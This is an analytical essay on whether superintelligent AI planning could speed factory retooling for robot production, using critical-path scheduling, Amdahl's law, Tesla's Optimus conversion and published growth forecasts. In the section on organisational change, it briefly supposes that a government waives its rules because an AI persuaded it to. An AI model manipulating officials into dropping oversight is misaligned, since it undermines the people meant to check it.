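# Whether superintelligent planning could shorten factory retooling

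## What retooling involves and how its shortest schedule is found

Retooling means changing an existing factory's equipment, layout and suppliers so that it makes a different product. A car plant retools when it switches to a new model, and it retools far more thoroughly when it switches from cars to robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a full retool of an American assembly plant can take 6 to 10 months. This estimate assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the retool.

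According to some forecasts of advanced AI, a superintelligent planner could retool a factory several times faster than people ever have. Such a planner would be far better than any human at design, scheduling and coordination, but it would still depend on existing machines and workers. It could decide which die a toolmaker should cut first, but the milling machine would still limit how fast the steel is cut. Whether the forecasts are plausible therefore depends on how much of a retooling schedule is spent making decisions and whether the rest of the project has to wait for them.

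### The six stages

Retooling starts with design. Engineers decide what the product is and how the plant will make it, and they produce drawings with tolerances, a parts list, a sequence of operations and a floor layout. Two other stages can make little progress without these documents. In supplier qualification, purchasing staff prove that a supplier can make a part to specification at the required rate. In equipment fabrication, toolmakers and machine builders make the plant's equipment. Much of it is dedicated tooling, such as dies, moulds and fixtures, which makes only one part or product. A toolmaker who starts before the drawing is final may cut an expensive block of steel into the wrong shape.

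Fabrication ends when the equipment is ready to ship. Installation crews, who have meanwhile cleared out the old line, set the new machines in place and connect power and data. Debugging, also called commissioning, means starting the equipment and correcting it until it runs as designed. This requires real parts, so it depends on the suppliers as well as the machine builders. The workers who will operate and maintain the line must also be trained by then. Ramp-up follows, lasting from the first saleable unit to full planned output.

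Tesla is now retooling its factory in Fremont, California. In 2026 it stopped making the Model S and Model X there and began replacing their lines with one for Optimus, its humanoid robot. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described the order of work to investors in April (Alvarez 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). Crews were removing the lines for small parts first, while the plant still assembled its last cars, and would remove final assembly last. They would then install the new machines, connect their wiring and communications, and run tests.

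Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives each production line a status: design development, construction (which includes installing tools), commissioning, early ramp or production. These statuses follow roughly the same order as the stages, but real stages overlap more than the labels imply. By October Tesla was building robots at Fremont while parts of the design were still changing, as Lambert reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

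### Three clocks

When people quote the length of a conversion, they may mean the time from the decision to convert until full output, from plant shutdown to restart, or from restart to full output (the ramp-up).

At Fremont the three differ greatly. Musk announced the conversion in late January 2026 and the last cars left the line in early May, according to 财联社's Chinese financial news report *马斯克发布大合照* (2026). Workers then tore out the old assembly lines in 46 days, according to a Tesla time-lapse video cited in 台灣產經新聞網's *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026). Robot production had not begun when Tesla issued its July update. EconoTimes's *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that it had begun by October 21, when Tesla listed the line's status as "Early Ramp". So the gap between the last car and the first robot was more than two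 months and at most five and a half.

Full output is much further off. The line's planned rate is a million robots a year, and Musk estimates that reaching it will probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). In early December he put large-scale production at around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*). The project will therefore take at least about 21 months from decision to full output.

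Yet Musk had spoken in April of a conversion in four months, which he called "an insanely fast speed". This is consistent with the 21-month figure, because the four months covered only the gap between stopping one line and starting the next. Dividing 21 by 4 would wrongly suggest a fivefold speedup, when both figures describe the same project. Comparing a wartime conversion, a press release and a forecast carries the same risk, because their durations are measured differently.

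A company can also shorten its shutdown without shortening the project. If machine builders make and test the new equipment elsewhere while the old line keeps running, the plant stands idle for fewer weeks, but full output arrives on the same date. For a forecast of how quickly factories could turn out robots, the interval from decision to full output matters most, because a restart by itself adds little. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) notes that Tesla's Cybertruck pickup took over a year to get from first production to meaningful volume, even though the company already knew how to make cars. Tesla similarly warns that the installed capacity it reports is not its current production rate.

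### Four kinds of time

Within any of the three intervals a week can go by for four different reasons, and a better planner affects each of them differently.

A superintelligent planner could nearly eliminate thinking time, the time people spend calculating, drawing, deciding and coordinating. Calculations that take an engineering department weeks would take hours, and everyone affected by a change to one part would learn of it without waiting for the next meeting.

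Queue time is the time a job spends waiting for a machine, person, shipment or approval. A planner can cut it where there is spare capacity, for example by sending work to an idle shop or ordering a slow item earlier. Where every suitable machine is already busy, starting one job earlier delays another, and waits grow steeply as a shop approaches full load. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, describe a project whose schedule called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available. Fitting the work to the 8 lengthened the project's longest chain of jobs by about 20%. The managers learned of the shortage in advance from the analysis, but they would still have needed 19 more mechanics to avoid the delay.

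Process time is the time during which a machine, crew, vehicle or material is doing the work, such as cutting, hauling, hardening or curing. A planner can shorten it only by using more machines or crews, or by choosing another process. In Kelley's example, a builder can pour ordinary concrete and wait a relatively long time for it to cure, or pour a quick-setting kind and wait less, but can't choose a curing time in between. Adding people also has limits, since a job that could employ ten workers may have floor space for only five. Kelley and Walker call the shortest time in which a job can be done, whatever the cost, its "crash duration".

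Trial time is time spent running real parts and equipment to learn what nobody could calculate. A planner can reduce it by learning more from each trial and so needing fewer, but it cannot always shorten an individual trial. Lambert reports that the problems Musk listed for Optimus in October included making sure the robot does not wear out after a month of use. Engineers can load a robot hand harder than normal to make it fail sooner, and a better model of wear would help them interpret the result, but they still have to run a real hand.

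A single stage can include several of these kinds of time. Design usually includes prototypes, which take trial time and process time as well as thinking. During debugging, engineers spend part of the time working out why a machine malfunctioned. An estimate of what a planner could save therefore has to split each stage into its kinds of time, rather than assume the whole design stage would disappear.

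### The critical path

Many retooling jobs run side by side, so the time saved on each job can't simply be added up to find the time saved on the whole project. The project's shortest possible duration is the length of its critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes the most time. A step's slack is how long it can slip without delaying the whole project.

The standard method for finding both is about seventy years old. *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) traces it to a December 1956 scheduling project at the chemical company DuPont, which worked with the computer maker Remington Rand. Kelley and Walker's 1959 paper is the usual source for the method, and a companion paper from 1961, *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling: Mathematical Basis*, sets out the mathematics. Kelley and Walker thought retooling car and appliance plants might be among its most fruitful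 uses.

The calculation has two passes. The forward pass starts at time zero and gives every job its earliest start, which is the moment when the last of the jobs it depends on finishes. The backward pass starts at the end date and gives every job its latest finish, which is the last moment that does not delay anything after it. Then

slack = latest finish − earliest start − duration

Kelley and Walker call a job's slack its "total float". A job with no slack is critical, and a delay to it delays the project by the same amount. The critical jobs form at least one unbroken chain from start to end.

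An invented factory example shows how this works. The durations below were chosen for easy arithmetic. Supplier qualification, equipment fabrication and training all start when design ends. Debugging cannot begin until installation, supplier qualification and training are all complete.

| Job (invented figures) | Duration, weeks | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
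| Design | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Equipment fabrication | 36 | 16 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Installation | 12 | 52 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Supplier qualification | 44 | 16 | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| Training | 10 | 16 | 26 | 64 | 38 |
| Debugging with ramp-up | 16 | 64 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The critical path runs through design, equipment, installation and debugging, which together take 80 weeks. The suppliers have 4 weeks of slack and training has 38, so even training the whole workforce in an afternoon would not bring full output forward. Denain and Rivière similarly expect most training for new robot factories to run in parallel with construction.

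DuPont's early tests give some idea of what better scheduling can gain with the same crews and machines. For a $10 million chemical plant, a team of engineers listed 156 design and delivery items and calculated that only seven deliveries were critical. The company's ordinary schedulers had missed three of the seven in their own list. The computed schedule was two months shorter at no extra cost, though Kelley and Walker admit that padding or error in the original estimate could explain the difference. Cutting another two months would have raised variable direct costs by only 1%, because only the critical jobs, about a tenth of the total, needed hurrying. DuPont did not run the project on this schedule, so these are calculated savings.

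The company did apply the method to maintenance shutdowns at its Louisville Works. The average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, a speedup of 1.34 times, which Kelley and Walker credit mainly to better analysis. They expected to reach 78 hours, or 1.6 times, once crews also worked faster on the critical jobs. The case was favourable because most of the jobs recurred at every shutdown and the plant did not have to wait for anyone to design and build a new production line. The gain was also measured against the hand-made schedules of the 1950s. Companies that already schedule by computer have taken some of this gain, so a superintelligent planner would have to find its savings in the time that remains.

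### Amdahl's law

If a planner finished the design instantly in the invented example, the whole project would take 64 weeks instead of 80, which is 1.25 times faster.

Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. The standard source, Amdahl (1967), *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued against relying on many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions computers executed went on housekeeping (moving and managing data), which appeared to be sequential. Amdahl thought a dedicated system might halve this share but would very probably not cut it to a third of its size. Halving it would leave 20% of the original work sequential, which would cap the speedup at five times however many processors shared the rest. Cutting it to a third would raise the cap to about seven.

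The paper contains no equations, and the formula that bears Amdahl's name is a later restatement. It follows in two lines. Let p be the share of the critical path that some improvement affects, and let s be how many times faster that share becomes. If the project used to take time T, the unaffected part still takes (1 − p)T and the affected part now takes pT/s. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

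speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p), the form used in *Moore's Law*, a UMSL lecture page. In the invented example, design takes 16 of the 80 weeks, so p is 0.2 and the cap is 1/0.8, or 1.25 again. If half of the design stage were prototype testing that the planner could not shorten, p would be 0.1 and the cap about 1.11.

| Share of the critical path affected (p) | That share goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantly |
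|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Removing thinking time alone would make retooling five times faster only if thinking filled 80% of the critical path. Anyone claiming a fivefold speedup therefore needs either evidence that people spend most of a conversion thinking or an explanation of how the planner would also speed up queues, processes and trials.

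A well-known reply to Amdahl in computing is that larger problems make the sequential part negligible, so very many processors become efficient again. Justin Rattner of Intel makes this point in a 2007 note printed with the reissue of Amdahl's paper. It applies only partly to factories. A planner directing fifty conversions at once could deliver fifty factories in the time of one, if the toolmakers and installers could serve them all. That would matter a great deal for total robot output, but each conversion would still take as long as before.

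### How the critical path moves

The formula assumes that the affected steps stay on the critical path. Suppose the planner in the invented example improves every step on that path, which shortens the project much more than instant design would. Design falls from 16 weeks to 4, equipment fabrication from 36 to 18, installation from 12 to 8, and debugging with ramp-up from 16 to 8. The project would then take 38 weeks instead of 80, making it 2.1 times faster.

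The project actually takes 56 weeks. Supplier qualification still needs 44 weeks after design, so it ends in week 48, and the 8 weeks of debugging can only start then, even though the new line is ready in week 30. The speedup is 80/56, or 1.43, and the critical path now runs through supplier qualification, which previously had slack.

The planner cut 22 weeks from equipment and installation, but only the first 4 shortened the schedule, because supplier qualification had only 4 weeks of slack. To benefit from all 22, the planner would have to cut supplier qualification from 44 weeks to 26.

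When Walker and Kelley presented their method, a listener from Boeing asked how the planner could be sure of noticing that a new critical path had replaced the old one. Walker answered that compressing a schedule adds critical paths and that the old one does not drop out entirely. That holds for their procedure, which shortens the critical jobs that are cheapest to shorten, a little at a time, and checks again whenever another chain becomes equally long. In the invented example the equipment did drop out, because the planner kept cutting it long after further cuts had stopped shortening the schedule. After saving four weeks, a competent planner would have turned to the suppliers as well and shortened both chains together, with each further week saved costing more than the last.

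When a product is new, the critical path may well move to its suppliers. On Tesla's July earnings call, Musk said that no supply chain existed for Optimus, whereas a new electric car could at least use existing suppliers for its wheels, mirrors and glass (transcript by AllMind AI). He expected the production ramp to be harder the newer the parts were. Musk had an interest in explaining a slow start, but the engineering reports support his account, since custom gears were still causing reliability concerns in October.

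Uncertain durations cause further delay. Kelley and Walker criticised PERT, a related method that the US Navy was using for its Polaris missile, for relying on each job's average duration. This made its dates too early, because a step with several predecessors has to wait for the last of them to finish. Suppose, in the invented 80-week schedule, that equipment and installation together are equally likely to take 42 or 54 weeks, an average of 48, and that supplier qualification is independently equally likely to take 36 or 52, an average of 44. Debugging then starts on average 50.5 weeks after design ends, although neither chain averages more than 48.

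The effect becomes severe with thousands of parts. Musk told investors in April that Optimus had 10,000 unique items and that production would move as fast as the slowest of them. If each part independently had a 99.99% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all 10,000 were ready would be about 37%. At 99.9% each, it would be less than one in 20,000. A planner could improve those odds by lining up a second supplier for every doubtful part, but it would first have to identify them. When nobody has mass-produced a part before, some of that knowledge comes only from making it.

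## What AI scenarios claim about converting factories

Forecasts of rapid robot production usually begin with car plants, because these already mass-produce complicated machines from many of the materials a humanoid robot needs. The forecasts differ on which factories are converted, who does the work, and which events mark the start and end of the conversion.

### From cars to a billion robots

The simplest version of the argument is in Todd's essay *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each comes to 135 billion kg. Todd supposes that converted plants could produce half this mass as robots weighing 80 kg each. That gives 844 million robots a year, which he rounds to a billion, reached "perhaps in under 5 years". He expects demand for them because a $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs only about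 $0.40 an hour in hardware.

The mass calculation supports the final production rate but not the five-year timeline. Todd bases the timeline on the car companies that switched to making tanks and aircraft within a few years during the Second World War. He starts from about 10,000 humanoids a year, so reaching a billion a year would require output to grow 100,000-fold, or tenfold every year for five years. He expects it to take far longer without the car plants. Tesla's car output more than doubled in many individual years, but even doubling every year, robot output would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 a year to a billion.

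Todd's five-year estimate assumes no help from AI. He guesses that superintelligence could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, which would shorten the five years to between six months and two and a half years. His guess includes robot labor as well as planning, because he expects the first robots to build more factories day and night. Better planning that still relied on human workers would therefore deliver only part of the gain.

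One reply to Todd gave a more detailed forecast. It assumes that superintelligences direct the whole process and that the government waives red tape. The AIs would study two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, along with the blueprints of current humanoids, and within a week they would have a plan for refitting existing factories. Carrying it out would take six months, by the end of which the factories would be making about a million slightly improved robots a year. Production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. The forecast estimates that people working at wartime intensity would take five years to reach that rate, which implies a fivefold speedup, within Todd's range.

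This forecast allows one week for planning and six months for carrying out the plan, so half a year of physical work remains even with nearly all the thinking time removed. The second half-year is harder to believe than the first, because output would have to rise a thousandfold after rising a hundredfold in the previous six months. The human comparison is also generous. By the forecast's own account of the wartime figures, American combat aircraft production grew tenfold over one to two years and then slowed to roughly doubling each year.

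### Conversion in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings. In the "race" ending, AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027. The United States and China then create special economic zones for new factories, where AI acts as central planner and the authorities waive red tape. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high pay. The AI gives them detailed instructions for building each factory through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million new robots a month.

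The "slowdown" ending gives more detail about conversion. In February 2028 the leading AI company starts buying a tenth of America's car factories. The country makes about a million cars a month, so *AI 2027* estimates that the converted plants might make 100,000 robots a month. Yet total production is on course for a million units a month by the middle of the year. That total includes autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids, so the tenfold difference has to come from these other machines or from additional factories. Design proceeds at superhuman speed in this story, and the remaining delays are physical, because companies still have to buy and assemble equipment, then produce and transport the machines.

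In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that with a million superintelligences in charge, conversion would go about five times faster than it did in the Second World War. They call this a reasonable guess that allows for bottlenecks, and add that they are very uncertain. They picture an AI on every worker's phone explaining which piece to install where, while the same system talks to every supplier and tracks every delivery. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, with their median estimates somewhat later. The note affects when the conversion would start but does not change its estimated speed.

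The two forecasts differ on how many robots a converted car plant could make. *AI 2027* assumes one robot per car, while Todd's mass calculation gives more than nine. Floor-space figures from Denain and Rivière support the lower ratio. They expect a humanoid factory to make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to a car plant's 0.1 cars. Their robot figure is weak evidence because it rests mainly on the stated target of one American factory, Agility's RoboFab, which so far makes a few hundred robots a year. If it is roughly right, converting every car plant in the world would yield 80 to 90 million robots a year instead of a billion.

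### The human-run baseline

Denain and Rivière's estimates are the best comparison for these claims because they deliberately leave out superintelligent direction and mostly set aside robots that help build more robots. They estimate that an American retool takes 6 to 10 months, based on Ford's plant in Louisville, which they say switched from combustion to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. A new plant takes two years or more in most Western countries, so retooling an old one saves a great deal of time in America. It saves little in China, where a new plant usually takes 10 to 12 months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic there when cost is not a constraint, since Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight.

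They also estimate that if demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would need unusual luck, partly because precision gears would run short.

| Forecast | What is converted or built | Who does the work | Clock | Output at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
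| Todd, without AI | The world's car plants | Existing companies | Under 5 years | About 1 billion robots a year |
| The reply to Todd | Existing factories, number not given | Companies under superintelligent direction | 1 week of planning, then 6 months | About 1 million a year |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Factories in special zones | Displaced workers whom AI instructs | December 2027 to the end of 2028 | 1 million robots a month |
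| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | At first, a tenth of US car plants | Workers whom AI instructs by phone | February 2028 to mid-2028 | 1 million units a month, of all kinds |
| Denain and Rivière | One US assembly plant | Ordinary staff | 6 to 10 months | One retooled plant |

Only the last row gives the time to convert a single plant. The other rows give times for growth in total output, which depends on how many conversions run at once and how fast each one goes. The six months in the reply to Todd is no shorter than the fastest human-run retooling in the last row. The forecast is bold because those six months also include preparing the suppliers and completing the ramp-up.

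### How fast factories could build more factories

Once the available car plants have been converted, further growth requires new plants. Forecasters usually describe the speed of this growth by a doubling time, which is how long a stock, such as the number of robots, takes to double. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar present as a rough research note, estimates an initial doubling time of about a year once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. It assumes today's physical technology and derives the estimate in two ways.

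One way to estimate how quickly manufacturing could copy itself is to compare the value of what factories make with the value of the factories. Each year, American manufacturing produces goods worth about half as much as its buildings and equipment. If all those goods were new factories and machines, the sector could copy itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that superhuman management might cut this time by a factor of two to four, which would outweigh some smaller corrections that would lengthen it.

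The other way is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, at the pace of the best workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to produce, it would earn that back in five months.

Forethought considers a five-month doubling time for robots too short. First, today's robot price includes only a small charge for factory space, because the owner spreads the cost of the building over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double every 12 months, each new building would have to pay for itself in one year, which would raise that part of the cost tenfold. Second, a new factory now takes one to two years to build, but doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks, about 50 times faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect this speed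 to raise costs greatly and think it probably needs significantly better technology. Both problems fade at a doubling time of around two years. Replacing human office work with cheap AI labour then brings their estimate back down to about a year, though one line in their appendix gives "a few years" instead.

In this account, retooling matters mainly at the beginning. While owners are still converting existing plants and machines to make robots, the robot industry can grow without waiting for new buildings. By the time it needs new buildings, robots may be cheaper and better.

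*AI 2027* supports a similar doubling time with a comparison of weights. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons. This comparison ignores the steelworks, mines and power stations that the plant depends on.

### Binder's growth model

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, brings in the whole supply chain. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. The details are in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer series of articles. If people consume nothing and the economy reinvests everything it makes, then

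x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every industry's annual output. Ax is the part that other industries use up as materials, and Dx is the part that replaces worn-out equipment. B gives the stock of buildings and machines that each industry needs per dollar of annual output, so gBx is the investment needed to expand every industry at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it.

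In a hypothetical economy with a single industry, each dollar of annual output uses up 40 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents' worth of equipment, and requires 80 cents' worth of equipment to produce. If the remaining 50 cents all goes to new equipment, the economy grows at 0.50/0.80, or 0.625 a year, and doubles in ln 2/0.625 years, which is about 13 months.

These are the results from the real tables for an economy in which robots and computers do all the work. Each row adds one assumption to those above it, and the doubling times follow from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

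| Assumption added | Doubling time, staffed day and night with normal stoppages | Doubling time, no stoppages at all |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining gets harder and fossil fuels need replacing | 12 months | 7 months |
| Buildings and equipment take time to become useful | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

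A revision in May 2026 made the robot and computer costs more realistic and moderately lowered the growth rates. The results don't depend heavily on those costs. Even if replacing a worker took ten times as much equipment, the economy would double in about two years at today's operating hours, before allowing for delays, mining costs or consumption.

These speeds apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today, but the fastest-growing economy would need about 17%. Because machine tools would be scarce at the start, Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years after human-level AI arrives. Robot output would rise from near zero to tens of millions a year within a few years. This is much slower than the forecasts based on car plants, although Binder assumes neither superintelligence nor any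 new technology beyond what replaces human labour.

### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

A half-built factory produces nothing, and waiting for it costs more when the rest of the economy is growing quickly. Suppose that each unit of capital makes *a* new units a year, and that a new unit starts work only after a delay of L years. The stock of capital K then follows

dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

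If the stock grows steadily at a rate g, it is proportional to e^(gt). Substituting this gives

g = a × e^(−gL)

With no delay, g equals *a*. A delay of six months has the following effect.

| New units per unit of capital each year (a) | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.6 months | 20.4 months |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 11.8 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 7.3 months |
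| 4 | 2.1 months | 4.9 months |

The delay lengthens the slowest economy's doubling time by less than a quarter and more than doubles the fastest one's. When the delay is long compared with the delay-free doubling time, g is roughly ln(aL)/L, so more productive machines speed growth only a little. Once g × L exceeds 1, cutting the delay by a few per cent speeds growth more than raising *a* by the same percentage. A planner who can shorten construction and installation therefore speeds growth more in an economy that already doubles every few months than in one that doubles every few years.

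In the full model, the relevant delays are shorter than the construction times because builders add materials gradually. The average brick or beam in a six-month project sits for only about three months before it becomes useful. With day-and-night staffing, an average delay of two years for buildings would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

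The delays matter more if factories also change their methods. The 2017 tables describe production by human workers, who need offices and driver's cabs and whose high wages lead companies to buy durable, labour-saving machines. Removing what only people need and using cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could cut the doubling time to four to eight months, even with existing technology. That estimate includes the time a manufacturer spends making a machine, but not the time the order waits in the backlog.

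### The argument from fast companies

The growth models show how fast production could expand if construction were quick, but they don't show that a superintelligence could make it quick. To argue that it could, the optimists point to differences between existing companies. SpaceX seems to have developed rockets about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin, so whatever bottlenecks the industry has did not prevent a fivefold gap. They argue that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, is one person thinking at human speed, while a superintelligence could run as many thousands of copies, each at least as far ahead of Musk as he is of ordinary competitors.

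*AI 2027* makes a similar argument, citing a statement by Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, that Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. Kokotajlo and colleagues take this "with a massive grain of salt" and say they would otherwise forecast much faster growth.

These comparisons do show that slow companies waste a lot of time. If one company takes ten years over a job and another takes two, the job can physically be done in two. But the comparison doesn't show how much faster it could be done. A still better manager might need one year, or 23 months if the fast company has already removed most of the avoidable delay. Blue Origin and SpaceX also differ in much besides management, including their aims and how they test. Gaps within ordinary industries are smaller. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile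 gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Productivity is not the same as retooling speed, but a fivefold gap looks more like an exception than a normal difference between good and average management.

The optimists also expect AI to need less experience than a human company, which improves by making thousands of units and correcting its mistakes. A superintelligence could study the records of many companies at once and learn more from each trial. In *AI 2027*, the AIs still run real-world experiments, but far fewer than human robot engineers would need, because they can also use good simulations and data from large existing robot fleets.

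How much experience a car plant's staff would need also depends on how different robots are from cars. A reader of Todd's essay objected that cars have loose tolerances and simple assembly, while robots need fine parts and careful calibration, and thought that mass production would take 20 years. Musk's complaint that Optimus had no existing supply chain supports this objection. An opposing view is that cars and robots are both made of motors, batteries, sensors and electronics, and that robots do not need the giant presses that some car bodies require. Denain and Rivière's account of precision gears gives this view some support, since making the gears requires micrometre tolerances but no clean rooms.

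### Tacit knowledge and unautomated steps

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that AI could get the necessary experience from records. In a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*), he imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and only the machines and textbooks remain. He says restarting the plants might take decades because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this knowledge. She also expects AI to become good at learning unfamiliar tasks by trying them, doing badly and improving, though she concedes that some time for trials would still be needed.

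Lee also objects that if a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there to do the other 1%, and that the same holds at thousands of other places. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a good prototype and 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots, based on experience with delivery robots and self-driving cars.

Binder answers the general form of this objection by arguing that if people must still do one task in twenty, the workers whom machines release from the other nineteen can do it, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This accounts for the number of workers but not for their location or the order of the work. A single human step on the critical path delays every factory waiting for it, even if plenty of people are free elsewhere.

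Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could do without people entirely, a much harder goal than retooling a factory with human workers. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years. They are closer on the arrangement in *AI 2027*. Lee accepts that AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he doubts that people would tolerate it. Both say they would watch the number of humanoid robots and their abilities. Cotra would push her dates back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, and Lee would bring his forward if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even with poor hands.

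The most pessimistic numerical estimate comes from an engineer who develops AI for a chip factory in the United States. It assumes capable humanoid robots and AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. Chip-making capacity would still grow only 20 to 30% faster than now over the next two to three years, at 8.4 to 9.1% a year instead of 7%. The factories depend on lithography machines from a single company whose suppliers can't expand quickly. A batch of test wafers can take months to get through the plant, and engineers can't yet simulate how thousands of process steps interact. The engineer is fairly confident about these bottlenecks but calls the percentage a guess. Chip plants are an extreme case, since they cost $10 billion or more and machines already do nearly all the routine work. The estimate also assumes fast AI of roughly human ability, so it doesn't establish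 a limit on what a superintelligence could do in a car plant.

### Organisational change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard AI as a transformative technology, but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI's abilities improve, and so to be the main limit on the pace of its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In a factory conversion, the people who limit the pace would include managers who want to approve each purchase, suppliers who distrust a new customer's forecasts, and officials who inspect the building.

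The fast scenarios mostly assume that these limits won't apply. *AI 2027* describes zones without red tape, filled with workers who follow the AI's instructions. In the reply to Todd, the government waives its rules, perhaps because the AI has persuaded it to. Binder answers the objection directly, arguing that slow adoption would at worst postpone an industrial explosion, and that a few years' delay hardly matters when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair reply to someone who doubts that the explosion will happen at all, but it doesn't help forecast retooling speed, because a few years is several times longer than the 6 to 10 months that people already need to retool a plant.

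## Designing the product and the production process

The design stage goes through seven steps, though a failed prototype often sends engineers back to an earlier one.

| Step | What it produces | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Product drawings and tolerances | The shape, material and permitted error of every part | Thinking |
| Process plan | The order of operations and a machine for each | Thinking |
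| Line layout and cycle-time balance | The position and workload of every station | Thinking |
| Tool and fixture design | Drawings for dies, moulds and part holders | Thinking |
| Prototype build | Working examples of the product | Process and trial |
| Durability test | Evidence of how long the product lasts | Trial |
| Design freeze | A version that suppliers and toolmakers can rely on | Thinking, plus queues for approval |

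A tolerance is the error a drawing permits. If five parts sit in a row and each may be 0.1 mm too long, the whole row may be 0.5 mm too long. Engineers can tighten the tolerances, but then machining takes longer and inspectors reject more parts, so process planners need a say in the drawings.

Balancing the cycle time means dividing the work so that no station holds up the others. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a single line that makes a million robots a year has to finish one every 31.5 seconds, even if it never stops. A task that takes 87 seconds would need three stations working side by side.

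Malik and Brem (2020), in *Man, machine and work in a digital twin setup*, took a small assembly cell through most of these steps. Two workers at a Danish company were putting together an eight-part battery pack by hand, and the plan was to match their output with one worker and a robot arm. Malik and Brem gave four tasks to the worker and four to the arm. They then built a digital twin, a computer model of the cell, to find out where the arm and the worker could reach, to time every task and to arrange the station. They also 3D-printed the fixtures. The robot and the worker still collided 14 times during the first 30 real assemblies, and Malik and Brem had to move the fixtures and restrict the arm's path. But at 87 seconds each, 30 assemblies would take only about 45 minutes, so the real trial the cell needed was very short.

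### What digital planning and AI have saved

Before BMW launches a new model, its planners check that the body won't hit anything as it moves down the production line. They used to guide a real body through the plant, often over several weekends, and in the paint shop they sometimes had to empty and clean the dip tanks first. According to Schmerbeck, in *BMW Group scales Virtual Factory*, this took almost four weeks. Planners now combine design data with 3D scans of the plant and finish the check in three days. These are BMW's own figures and cover only this check. BMW also expects virtual planning to cut its production planning costs by up to 30%.

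General Motors reports larger gains on single calculations. *How GM's designers use AI to accelerate their creative vision* (GM, 2026) says a round of aerodynamic design used to take about two weeks, because designers sent a shape to the engineers and waited for the results. It now takes about a minute with an AI model trained on the company's earlier simulations. *How GM's AI and virtual labs are rewriting the vehicle development playbook* (GM, 2026) says each roof-crush analysis now takes less than 5 minutes instead of 8 to 40 hours, which is at least 96 times faster.

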